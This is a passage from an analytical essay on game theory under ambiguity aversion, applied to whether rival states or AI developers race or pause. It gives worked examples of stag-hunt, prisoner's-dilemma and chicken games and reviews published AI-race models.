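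The best guess matters in these definitions because a player who considers only the worst case may have no reason to prefer one action to another. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) studies players who know nothing about each other's preferences, not even probabilities. In one example, two people try to meet at one of four places on a street, and neither knows which places the other likes. If some types of the other person would go to one end and some to the other, every choice has the same worst outcome, no meeting. A worst-case player is then indifferent among all four places, even those where a meeting is impossible. By Nehama's formula, more than 96% of the combinations of plans in this game are worst-case equilibria. Nehama proposes breaking ties by comparing the best outcomes.

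Eichberger and colleagues suspect that players' distrust fades as they watch each other, but players mainly learn about actions that someone has tried. *Selfconfirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2012) combined smooth ambiguity aversion with the requirement that players' beliefs fit the evidence they have accumulated. Ambiguity about what would happen after an untried move can then survive any amount of experience and deter players from making it. Rivals in an AI race have even less to learn from, since they may face the decisive choice only once.

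### Doubt about the circumstances

In the games studied by Hanany and colleagues, players correctly forecast each other's strategies but face ambiguity about facts on which those strategies may depend, such as a rival's costs or private information. A government might know exactly how a competing laboratory would respond to good and to bad safety results, but have no trustworthy probability for which results the laboratory has seen. The laboratory's conduct is then ambiguous to the government too. In equilibrium, each player maximizes the smooth ambiguity value of its strategy, given the other players' strategies.

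Their main example is a peace negotiation between two small countries, which a large country wants to succeed. If they make peace, the large country favors one of them, which gets 5, and the other gets 4. If either walks out, the large country can punish one, which gets 0 while the other gets 10, or stay neutral, which gives each 6. Suppose first that both small countries are ambiguity-neutral and have the same beliefs. Their payoffs add up to 9 after peace and to at least 10 after a breakdown, so at least one of them expects to gain by walking out, and peace fails.

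Now suppose the large country bases its choice on a signal with unknown odds. Under signal I it would punish country 1 after a breakdown and favor country 2 after peace, and under signal II it would do the reverse. The small countries give equal weight to a prior on which the signal is certainly I and one on which it is certainly II, and both use φ(x) = −exp(−ax). Each gives more weight to the signal that is bad for it. When a is about 0.22, country 1 acts as if signal I had a 5/9 chance and country 2 acts as if signal II did. Those chances add up to more than one, and they are just high enough to deter both countries from causing a breakdown. Peace is an equilibrium at that level of ambiguity aversion and above.

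The threat must also be credible. The large country gets 1 for punishing the country that walked out, 0 for punishing the other, and x for staying neutral. If x is above 1, it would never punish, and the small countries, knowing this, would walk out. A stricter test requires the large country to hold the same view of who walked out whichever signal it saw. Under that test, x can be at most 0.5.

Economists disagree about whether deliberate ambiguity gives a player an advantage. Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, review a model by Bade in which it never does and an example by Riedel and Sass in which it can.

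Hanany and colleagues also prove that ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of equilibria that could arise under some belief the players share. Every equilibrium that is possible for ambiguity-neutral players remains possible for ambiguity-averse ones, and in some games, such as the peace negotiation, new ones appear. If the players' beliefs may differ, ambiguity aversion no longer enlarges the set. An observer could then explain the peace without ambiguity aversion by supposing that each small country thinks it is the more likely target. For rivals who have seen the same evidence about AI, ambiguity aversion thus widens the range of conduct an outsider must consider possible.

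For a fixed belief, ambiguity aversion can also remove equilibria. In another of their examples, two players both choose an action worth 0 to each under one prior and 3 under the other. A player who switches gets 1 for certain. Ambiguity-neutral players who weight the priors equally stay, because staying has an expected value of 1.5, but sufficiently ambiguity-averse players switch.

### Randomizing as a hedge

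In reply to Ellsberg, Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that a player can remove ambiguity by tossing a coin, for example to choose which color to bet on in the urn problem. If players in a game can hedge this way, much of the caution in these models may disappear.

State B, which had an a of 1 and preferred to pause, shows how much this matters. If B races with probability q, the values under its two estimates of p are 0.9q and −0.5q, instead of the +0.9 and −0.5 it gets from racing for sure. Under the smooth rule, B then prefers a q of about 42% to either pausing or racing for sure. Greater ambiguity aversion lowers this probability, to about 8% when a is 5, but never to zero. A maxmin state would still pause for sure, because its worst case is −0.5q, which is highest when q is zero. Randomizing helps a maxmin player only when her actions do badly in different circumstances, as bets on red and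 black do.

If the coin lands on "race," State B faces the gamble it had rejected and would rather pause. The hedge therefore works only if B commits itself to the result in advance, or if it judges the whole plan before the toss and never reconsiders. Models differ on whether players can hedge this way. Hanany and colleagues let players value mixtures as hedges. In the peace negotiation, a small country that could only stay or walk out would need an a of about 0.04 to stay. The required value is 0.22 because the country can also walk out with a small probability, which tempts it more than walking out for certain. Eichberger and colleagues have players choose a single action. When an equilibrium contains several actions, they reflect only the rival's uncertainty about which one the player will choose. In Lehrer's work, which Eichberger and Kelsey review, players regard even their own mixed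 strategies as ambiguous.

Eichberger and Kelsey consider it unresolved whether players can hedge by randomizing. A government seems unlikely to flip a coin to decide whether to race, or to abide by the result if it did. For a decision of that size, it is probably safer to assume that players cannot hedge this way.

### How pessimism about the rival changes speed

Doubt about a rival can make a player speed up or slow down. Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, analyzed this effect in symmetric games where each player's payoff depends on the total of the others' actions. The direction depends on whether the rival's action helps or hurts the player, and on whether the game has strategic complements, where a player wants to do more when the rival does more, or strategic substitutes, where she wants to do less.

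In a race, the action is speed, and suppose the rival's speed hurts. Let s be a player's own speed and r her rival's, both between 0 and 10, with one of these payoffs:

- **Complements:** u = (2 + r/2)s − s²/2 − 6r
- **Substitutes:** u = (6 − r/2)s − s²/2 − 6r

Both payoffs fall as r rises. The marginal benefit of going faster is 2 + r/2 − s under complements and 6 − r/2 − s under substitutes. A player's best speed is the one at which this benefit is zero, which is 2 + r/2 under complements and 6 − r/2 under substitutes. In the Nash equilibrium of each game, both players choose speed 4.

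Now make both players pessimists who put 20% of the weight on the worst case.

1. The worst case is a rival at top speed, 10, whatever the player herself does.
2. She therefore responds as if the rival's speed were 0.8r + 2. If she forecasts 4, she responds as if it were 5.2.
3. Under complements, a faster rival makes her own speed more valuable, so her best speed rises to 4.6. Under substitutes it makes her own speed less valuable, so her best speed falls to 3.4.
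4. The rival does the same, and each adjusts to the other. Under complements they push each other up to 5. Under substitutes, each one's slowing encourages the other to recover a little, and they settle at about 3.6.

When a rival's speed hurts a player, pessimism makes the player move faster if their speeds are strategic complements and slower if they are strategic substitutes. Both effects reverse when the rival's action helps the player, because the worst case is then a rival who does very little.

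The abstract of the 2002 article states the opposite signs. But it also reports that uncertainty increases donations to a public good. Other people's donations help a donor and usually reduce her wish to give, so this result agrees with the derivation here and contradicts the abstract's general statement. *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2006) restates the 2002 result for complements with the signs derived here and proves it again for players who may be partly optimistic.

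Competition between firms illustrates both cases. When firms choose how much to produce, a rival's output lowers a firm's profit, and outputs are usually substitutes. Eichberger and colleagues show that pessimistic firms then produce less, which raises prices. When firms choose prices instead, a rival's high price raises a firm's profit, and prices are usually complements, so pessimistic firms charge less.

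The rule is less reliable under substitutes, where Eichberger and Kelsey found no general result when the players differ. If only one player in the example is a pessimist, she slows to 3.25 and her neutral rival speeds up to about 4.4. Under complements, the same change raises both speeds, hers to 4.75 and the rival's to about 4.4. A pessimistic government could therefore make its rival race harder in either kind of game.

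### When players hope for the best

An optimist gives extra weight to the best case, in which the rival does not move at all. With the same 20% of distrust, she responds as if the rival's speed were 0.8r, and the rule reverses:

| Both players' attitude | Speed under complements | Speed under substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pessimists | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Optimists | 3.3 | 4.3 |

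Most people are probably somewhere between pure pessimism and pure optimism. A player who divides her distrust between the worst and best cases behaves like a pessimist if their weighted average is above the speed she would otherwise forecast, which is 4 here. This happens when she puts more than 40% of the distrust on the worst case. The cutoff depends on how extreme the two cases are. If she thought the rival could reach a speed of 20, the cutoff would fall to 20%, so she could put most of her distrust on the best case and still respond as a pessimist.

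When players' actions are strategic complements, their attitude to ambiguity can also decide which of several equilibria survives. Eichberger and colleagues show this in a game where two sides each choose how much effort to put into peace, from 0 to 1. Suppose effort costs each side half its amount. Peace is worth 1 to each if both make a full effort, and otherwise each side's benefit is a tenth of the square of their total effort. Without ambiguity, there is an equilibrium where both make a full effort and another where both make none. Once distrust exceeds 50%, pessimists make no effort and optimists make a full one, whatever they forecast. Each side benefits from the other's effort, so pessimism lowers effort, consistent with the rule. Restraint in a race would work the same way if it helped the rival and each side wanted to hold back more when the other did.

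Optimism can even benefit the player who has it. Eichberger and colleagues show that a firm's owner gains by hiring a manager more optimistic than herself, whether firms compete on quantity or on price. The same happens in the race example when one player is an optimist and the other is neutral. The optimist goes at 3.5 under complements and 4.5 under substitutes. The rival slows from 4 to 3.75 in both games, and the optimist ends up better off than if she had trusted her forecast. The rival slows only because it expects her to act on her optimism, so a government that hides its optimism would lose the advantage.

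## Can doubt about the danger make a mutual pause stable?

A mutual pause is stable when neither player would gain by racing while the other holds back. This depends on four quantities: p, the probability of loss of control if someone races; W, a player's gain from winning with a safe AI; L, the harm to a player if its rival wins with a safe AI; and D, the harm to each player if the winner loses control.

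### The race-or-pause game

Two players choose at the same time. If both pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. If only one races, it finishes first. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the winner's AI matters, so the danger is the same with two racers as with one. A player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pD |
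| **Race** | (1 − p)W − pD | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

If the rival races, racing beats pausing by (1 − p)(W + L)/2. This is positive whenever p is below 1, so a player who is sure the rival will race should race too. The expected harm from catastrophe, pD, does not affect the comparison because the player faces it either way.

Against a rival who pauses, racing is better only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means

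p < W/(W + D).

The game is normally a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. With W = 1 and D = 9, the threshold is 10%. The lone firm in the earlier examples had the same threshold, because a player whose rival pauses is in the same position as a player with no rival.

This version of the game comes from a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. It answers commentators such as Hunter Ash, who argued that a pact to stop could work only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%", because a side that stopped could lose everything to a side that secretly carried on. But L does not appear in the threshold, because a player suffers L only if the rival wins, and a rival who pauses never wins. The threshold would reach 50% only if loss of control were no worse than winning is good.

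One reader of the post thought this possible. A leader who expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might also expect it to save him from aging and death, which would make W enormous. If W equals D, a 15% chance of catastrophe still leaves the players in a prisoner's dilemma. The ratio of D to W therefore matters as much as p, and people disagree about both.

L does affect the game when the danger is very small. If losing is less bad than winning is good, both players prefer a joint race to a joint pause when p is low enough, so they have no reason to negotiate. With L = 0.5, W = 1 and D = 9, this happens when p is below about 2.7%.

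Some AI executives talk like players in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would want to race even if every competitor paused, but might give the same answer in public, because in both games every player is better off when rivals pause.

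### Thresholds in the published models

Other models define the turning point differently. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most tasks, gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers misuse and great-power conflict as well as loss of control.

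Accelerating against a baseline rival thus brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) at a cost of c. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, joint restraint and joint acceleration are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 25%, for example, the gain is 1.5, and joint restraint is stable only if the countries believe the shared cost exceeds 1.5. As in the simpler game, the cost no longer affects a country's choice once its rival accelerates.

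Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns on ordinary AI until it does. Restraint can survive even when the gain from accelerating exceeds c, provided that careful development earns higher returns in the meantime and AGI is probably not close. A mutual pause therefore does not always need a high p. But in this model it does require both countries to see the same risks and rewards, and the RAND researchers list differing perceptions among the factors they left out.

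Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one state a technological lead and measure the cost of losing control in multiples of the value of a safe win. They find four "strategic worlds":

- **Preemption:** the only equilibrium is a race.
- **Trust:** a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria.
- **Safe Harmony:** each state pauses whatever the other does.
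- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas put the boundaries at these costs:

| Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1 on their scale) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Moderate (0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

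More uncertainty makes pausing easier here. When luck counts for more in the race, cutting corners improves a state's chances by less, so the state has less reason to do it. The effect does not depend on ambiguity aversion, because the states know the odds exactly.

The base game has no Safe Harmony for any p below 1, because a player who pauses against a racer is certain to lose and does nothing to reduce the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses keeps developing with maximum safety and may still come first. When uncertainty is low, an evenly matched state that pauses against a racer wins about 18% of the time, and there is no catastrophe when it wins. Whether a mutual pause can be stable therefore depends partly on how far a state can lower the danger by holding back alone, which is an empirical question.

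All of these boundaries assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues support the figure with surveys, including the one by Grace and colleagues. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while respondents to an older survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. These figures give no reason to choose 15% in particular. In the base game with D = 9, a state that estimated the risk at 5% rather than 15% would be in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt.

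The same team argues that since 2023 governments have come to see loss of control as more harmful, which would lower the threshold. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the team's companion essay, concedes that investment and rhetoric still suggest the major powers expect more benefit than harm from racing.

Several other works move from a prisoner's dilemma toward a game in which cooperation is possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, because the decisive power that motivates the race also makes it dangerous. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with mutual sabotage between the United States and China and finds that accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lowers the payoff from racing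 alone until it equals that of a joint pause. This improvement is fragile because racing is still as good as pausing if the rival pauses, and better if the rival races.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously, and disaster can strike whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and a lasting joint slowdown is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels permanent racing no longer is. The last result again depends on the leader being able to avoid some risk by slowing down alone for a while.

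In all these models the players know the danger or act on a single estimate of it. As of December 2026 there appears to be no published model of an AI race between ambiguity-averse players. The nearest works each lack some part of it:

- *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) deals with uncertainty about rivals' capabilities.
- Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show that firms may race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but those firms maximize ordinary expected payoffs.
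- *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions Knightian uncertainty in its discussion and not in its equations.
- Koh and Sanguanmoo apply worst-case reasoning to a regulator, not to rivals.
- *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on Eric Drexler's blog, argues informally that radical uncertainty favors cooperation.

The results below are therefore new calculations that apply the standard decision rules to the base game. There are no published results to check them against.

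### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Let W = L = 1 and D = 9, and suppose both states have the two estimates of p from the earlier examples, 0.01 and 0.15, with equal faith in each. The payoffs are:

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.08 (the average) | p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | +0.90 | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| Pause together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race together | −0.09 | −0.72 | −1.35 |
| Pause alone | −1.08 | −1.64 | −2.20 |
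| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Two ambiguity-neutral states use the middle column. Each would get 0.20 by racing while the other paused, so a joint pause is not stable. Both end up racing and get −0.72 each.

Two maxmin states use the right-hand column, because every payoff that involves a race is lowest when p is 0.15. Racing alone is now worth −0.50, less than the 0 from a joint pause, so neither wants to break the pause. The pause is now stable only because their attitude to not knowing p has changed.

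The pause also leaves the ambiguity-averse states better off by the neutral states' estimate, with a payoff of 0 instead of −0.72. Both kinds of state would like to avoid the race, but neutral states cannot because each would take advantage of the other's restraint. Ambiguity aversion removes the temptation to do so.

The cutoffs for the other rules are the same as in the one-player example. State B, the smooth player with a = 1, would therefore also keep a joint pause, assuming that states cannot hedge by randomizing.

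Ambiguity aversion does not eliminate the stag hunt's other equilibrium, in which both states race. If its rival races, a state does better by racing too, by 0.99 if p is 0.01 and by 0.85 if p is 0.15. Because racing is better under every estimate of p, it is also better under every decision rule that respects those estimates, so a state would not pause while its rival races, whatever its attitude toward p. In this game, doubt about the danger therefore cannot end a race that both sides expect, although it can protect a pause that both expect.

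Ambiguity aversion changes the game only when the average estimate is below W/(W + D) and some estimate the state takes seriously is above it. Experts disagree about AI widely enough to make this plausible, but it depends on which experts the state listens to and how bad it thinks loss of control would be.

Better knowledge of p can undo such a pause, just as it can remove a lone player's reason for restraint. If researchers established that p was exactly 8%, both states would face the prisoner's dilemma again.

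### Adding doubt about the rival

A stable pause still requires each side to expect the other to keep it. Take a maxmin state that judges the danger at 0.15. It forecasts that the rival will pause but puts a weight q on the worst thing the rival could do, which is to race. Then:

- Pausing is worth −2.2q.
- Racing is worth −0.5(1 − q) − 1.35q.

The two are equal when q = 0.5/1.35, or about 0.37. Below that weight the state pauses, and if its rival reasons the same way, a joint pause is an equilibrium under ambiguity. Above it the state races, even though it still thinks the rival is most likely to pause. The direction of this effect agrees with the rule for complements in the previous section, since racing is more attractive when the rival races.

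A partly pessimistic state can tolerate more distrust than a fully pessimistic one. If it divides its distrust evenly between the rival's best and worst actions, it keeps pausing until its total distrust exceeds 74%.

The two doubts pull against each other. When W and L are equal, the largest tolerable weight on a racing rival is 1 − (1 − p)W/(pD), where p is the highest estimate the state takes seriously:

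| Highest estimate of p | Largest weight on a racing rival at which the state still pauses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 12% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.74 |

The more a state fears the technology, therefore, the less it needs to trust its rival to keep pausing. State B is just above the threshold, so even slight suspicion is enough to end its pause. Under its smooth rule, racing alone is only slightly worse than a joint pause, and it gives up the pause once it assigns a probability of about 3.5% to the rival racing. With an a of 5, it would keep pausing until that probability reached about 35%, close to the maxmin figure.

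The cost of losing, L, had no effect on the threshold, but it strongly affects the tolerable weight. Raising L from 1 to 3 lowers that weight at p = 0.15 from 0.37 to 0.23. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats domination by a rival state as being as bad as catastrophe, an admitted simplification. In the base game that would mean an L of 9, and a state would start racing at a weight of only about 0.11. Ash's worry about a rival who builds in secret is therefore partly justified. It can make the pause too frightening to try, although it does not turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

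Now suppose a state plans for the worst on both counts and treats its rival as certain to race. Pausing then yields −2.2 and racing −1.35, so it races. It would do the same at any p below 1, however small its chance of keeping control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes officials who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed unacceptable. Officials who are sure the other side will not stop could make this choice without being reckless or badly informed about the technology.

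The closest published parallel is *Racing to Ruin*, in which Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. When two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately, low trust makes every equilibrium a race to disaster, while intermediate trust allows either an immediate stop or a race. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Trust in their model is an ordinary probability, without ambiguity, but a pessimist who gives extra weight to the worst case would act much as if trust were lower.

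Abraham and colleagues recommend inspections and other ways of detecting a race, which could reduce this doubt. These measures do not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, better detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can hide new models for a time before deploying them, so at intermediate hazards a joint slowdown may survive only if that time is short enough.

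A state's own actions can also change what it has to fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that starts racing makes its opponent more likely to follow. If so, a state that races because q is too high may also raise its rival's q. They take no position on whether to race against a rival who is certain to race regardless, but they doubt that such rivals exist.

### When only one side dislikes ambiguity

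Suppose one state is ambiguity-averse (a maxmin player) and the other is neutral, with the same evidence and payoffs as before. The neutral state puts p at 0.08 and races whatever the other does, because racing gives it 0.20 rather than 0 if the other pauses, and −0.72 rather than −1.64 if the other races. The averse state foresees this. It values pausing at −2.20 and racing at −1.35, so it races too.

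The only equilibrium is a joint race, as it would be between two neutral states, so one side's caution doesn't change the outcome. The same is true of States A and B, which differ only in how much they dislike ambiguity. With no rival, B paused and A raced. As rivals they both race, and an observer would see no difference in their behavior.

The neutral state would join a pause only if its average estimate rose above 10%, it came to see loss of control as worse, or winning became less valuable. For example, at an average estimate of 8%, raising D from 9 to 12 would be enough for it to join.

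More realistically, a state may not know its rival's attitude. An averse state that attributes all the danger to a neutral rival's racing will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that the rival is also averse and will pause. That chance may be ambiguous too. If the state's estimates of it range from 50% to 90%, the midpoint of 70% would be high enough for it to pause, but a maxmin state acts on the lowest estimate, 50%, and races. Two states that both dislike ambiguity could therefore race because neither can be sure that the other will pause.

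The two states can't easily settle the matter by talking. A neutral state gains 0.92 if it persuades its rival to pause while it races, so it has good reason to say it is alarmed about unknowable risks. Actions that would hinder a state planning to race, such as opening its data centers to inspectors, would be more convincing.

The averse state's decision to follow its rival into the race also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption and note that relaxing it could change the game. Suppose the averse state's worst-case estimate of the danger is 15% with one racer but rises above about 24% with two. It then does better to pause alone than to join its rival in racing.

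## What does an ambiguity-averse player do in a game of chicken?

In the race-or-pause game, a second racer adds no danger, so a state that expects its rival to race should race too. If a joint race is instead much more dangerous than a lone one, the state does better to pause and let the rival win. The game is then chicken, and a state that distrusts its rival will pause rather than race.

Let p₁ be the danger of losing control when one state races and p₂ the danger when both do. With W = L = 1 and D = 9 as before, a p₁ of 8% and a p₂ of 25% give these payoffs:

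| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −1.64 |
| **Race** | +0.20 | −2.25 |

Each state would most like to race alone, but it would rather pause than join a rival who is racing. This ranking requires p₁ to be below the same 10% threshold as before. When W and L are equal, it also requires

p₂ > p₁ + (1 − p₁)L/D.

With a lone danger of 8%, the joint danger has to exceed 18.2%. If losing to a rival were three times as bad (L = 3), the joint danger would have to exceed 31%.

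### Why a second racer might add danger

For the game to be chicken, a second racer would have to add about ten percentage points of danger. If both states finish and each one's AI has an independent 8% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 15.4%, which is still too low to make the game chicken. Competition would also have to make each developer more careless. If it raised each one's own risk from 8% to 13.4%, the chance that at least one AI escapes would be 25%.

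There are reasons to expect some increase. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that racing leaves less room for cautious development and gives society less time to adapt. A state with a rival close behind has more reason to hurry than one racing alone. Katzke and Futerman add the danger of war, since a state might attack a competitor's superintelligence project if it saw the project as a threat to its existence. A war as harmful as loss of control would count the same way in the payoffs. But a state that has paused might feel even more threatened by a lone racer, so this danger may not grow when a second state joins the race.

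Published models of AI races give little support for treating them as games of chicken. In one equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader pauses while the follower races. The follower adds no danger until it catches up, so the leader is not yielding to a threat, even though the outcome resembles that of chicken.

The Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues also resembles chicken when one state leads, because the leader pauses and the laggard races. When the states are evenly matched, however, they give up racing in the reverse of the order expected in chicken. As the harm from losing control rises, a state stops racing against a pausing rival before it stops racing against a racing one.

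### How distrust leads both players to pause

Without ambiguity, chicken, also called hawk-dove, has three equilibria (*Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, 2020). In two, one player insists and the other gives way, and in the third both randomize. With the payoffs above, when both randomize, each state races about 25% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.40, and both race at once about 6% of the time.

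Now take a pessimist who forecasts that her rival will pause but puts a weight q on the worst thing the rival could do, which is to race:

- Racing is worth 0.20(1 − q) − 2.25q.
- Pausing is worth −1.64q.

The two are equal when q = 0.20/0.81, or about 0.25. At any higher weight she pauses, even though she thinks the rival will most likely pause too, in which case she would gain by racing.

The newcomer who stayed out of a monopolist's market was in a similar position. According to Eichberger and colleagues, the newcomer's cutoff equals the profit from entering peacefully divided by the sum of that profit and the loss from a price war. The sizes of the profit and the loss therefore matter to a pessimist, although they note that these sizes don't matter in a Nash equilibrium with entry as long as both are positive. In the AI race, she pauses only when q exceeds 0.56 if the joint danger is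 20%, but once q exceeds 0.16 if the danger is 30%.

If both states are this pessimistic, both pause. Each forecasts the other's action correctly, so the result is an equilibrium under ambiguity. It is not a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, because a state that fully trusted its forecast would race and gain 0.20. Distrusting their forecasts leaves both states better off, since each gets 0 instead of the −0.40 it would expect if both randomized. It also removes the danger, which is about 4.5% when both randomize and 8% when one races.

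In the stag hunt, the same kind of distrust had the opposite effect and ended a pause. The effect depends on how much danger a second racer adds, so a state that cannot estimate that danger may not know whether its distrust is a reason to race or to pause.

A weight of 0.25 is close to an estimate based on people's choices about financial markets. Eichberger and Kelsey (2007), in *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, report that Kilka and Weber estimated an average degree of ambiguity of 0.52, divided evenly between the best and worst cases, which puts 0.26 on the worst case. A state with those averages would be barely cautious enough to pause. The weight on the best case makes no difference here, because the best case is a rival who pauses, which the state already forecasts. However, investment choices are weak evidence of how a government would treat a rival.

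### How a bolder rival can exploit caution

A pessimist with a weight above 0.25 pauses whatever she forecasts. If her rival is ambiguity-neutral and knows this, it races and gets 0.20, while she gets −1.64. Racing too would give her −2.25, so she does better by pausing. This outcome is one of the ordinary Nash equilibria of chicken, and the states' different attitudes to ambiguity determine which one pauses.

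Racing is worthwhile for the rival only if it thinks the cautious state is at least 75% likely to pause. The cautious state can therefore partly protect itself by keeping its rival unsure of its plans, but this also makes it more likely that both will race.

*Elements of Game Theory* (2015), a tutorial, points out that nobody can opt out of chicken against an insistent opponent, because refusing to play amounts to giving way. A player who visibly commits to never giving way beats any rational opponent. If the game is repeated, early wins also give the bold player a reputation that makes later opponents more likely to yield. So a government that paused during one generation of AI models might face a more confident rival in the next.

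Ambiguity-averse players are also at a disadvantage in some games other than chicken. In an appendix to their work on games with ambiguity, Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji construct a three-player game in which one player does better when the other two are sufficiently ambiguity-averse than in any equilibrium where those two are ambiguity-neutral.

A state could try to avoid exploitation by appointing a bolder leader. *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2009) studies games in which players choose how optimistic to be before they choose their actions. It proves that, in a class of symmetric games, pessimism cannot be the best attitude against every choice the other player might make. The theorem applies to games where players choose an amount, such as how much to invest, but something similar holds in chicken.

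Suppose each state can appoint either a cautious leader who always pauses or a bold one who always races. Against a cautious rival, a bold leader gets 0.20 and a cautious one gets 0. Against a bold rival, a cautious leader gets −1.64 and a bold one gets −2.25. Choosing a leader is therefore another game of chicken with the same payoffs. If both states appoint bold leaders to gain an advantage, both race, which is the worst outcome for each.

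### How doubt about the danger can create chicken

So far the states have known p₁ and p₂ and been uncertain only about each other. Uncertainty about p₂ can itself turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. Suppose both states know that the danger is 8% if only one of them races (p₁), but they have two estimates of the danger if both race (p₂), 8% and 22%, and trust them equally. The first estimate implies that a second racer adds no danger, and the second implies that it adds 14 percentage points.

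| Joint danger | 8% | 15% (the average) | 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Pause together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause alone | −1.64 | −1.64 | −1.64 |
| Race together | −0.72 | −1.35 | −1.98 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |

An ambiguity-neutral state uses the average and races whatever its rival does. A maxmin state uses the 22% estimate and would rather pause than join a race. A smooth state might do either, depending on how ambiguity-averse it is. State B, with an ambiguity aversion of 1, would still join the race, and its aversion would have to exceed about 1.7 for it to prefer pausing.

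Two neutral states race each other and get −1.35 each. Two maxmin states that trust their forecasts end up with one racing and one pausing, unless they randomize. If they instead distrust each other enough to put more than 0.37 of the weight on the rival racing, both pause. Doubt about the joint danger and doubt about the rival therefore both favor a pause in chicken, whereas they had opposite effects in the stag hunt.

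When a neutral state faces a maxmin one, the neutral state races and the maxmin state gives way. In the earlier game without added danger, the maxmin state joined the race and its caution changed nothing. Here its caution cuts the danger from an average of 15% to 8%. The neutral state estimates that it gains 1.55 from this and that the maxmin state loses 0.29. The maxmin state gives way because it judges a joint race by the worst-case estimate of 22%.

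Doubt about the lone danger can remove the temptation to race. Suppose the joint danger is known to be 25%, while the two estimates of the lone danger are 1% and 15%. At 15%, racing alone is worth −0.50. Pausing alone is worth −2.20, slightly better than the −2.25 from a joint race. A maxmin state therefore pauses whatever its rival does. A neutral state that averages the estimates to 8% still faces a game of chicken, and will race if it knows the other state will pause.

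### Threats that leave something to chance

Nuclear strategists have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s. A government would not deliberately start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, so a threat to do so is not credible. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government lets a crisis reach a point where war might start without anyone choosing it. The other side may then back down to end the danger. Two states in an AI race also share the risk of an outcome neither would choose, and each may hope the other will stop first.

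Nobody knows the precise odds of disaster in a nuclear crisis or an AI race. The Israeli strategist Yehoshafat Harkabi saw this as an advantage, writing that "it is not certainty, but rather doubt, that deters." But the state making the threat faces the same danger if the other side does not back down.

In the example with two estimates of the joint danger, unknown odds strengthen the threats of the less ambiguity-averse state and weaken those of the more averse one. Suppose a neutral state announces that it will race whatever happens. The threat is credible because the state would rather race than pause even if its rival also raced, so a maxmin rival gives way. If a maxmin state makes the same threat, a neutral rival races anyway, and the maxmin state backs down. When both states are maxmin, each would give way if it were sure the other would not, so the advantage goes to whichever can commit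 itself first.

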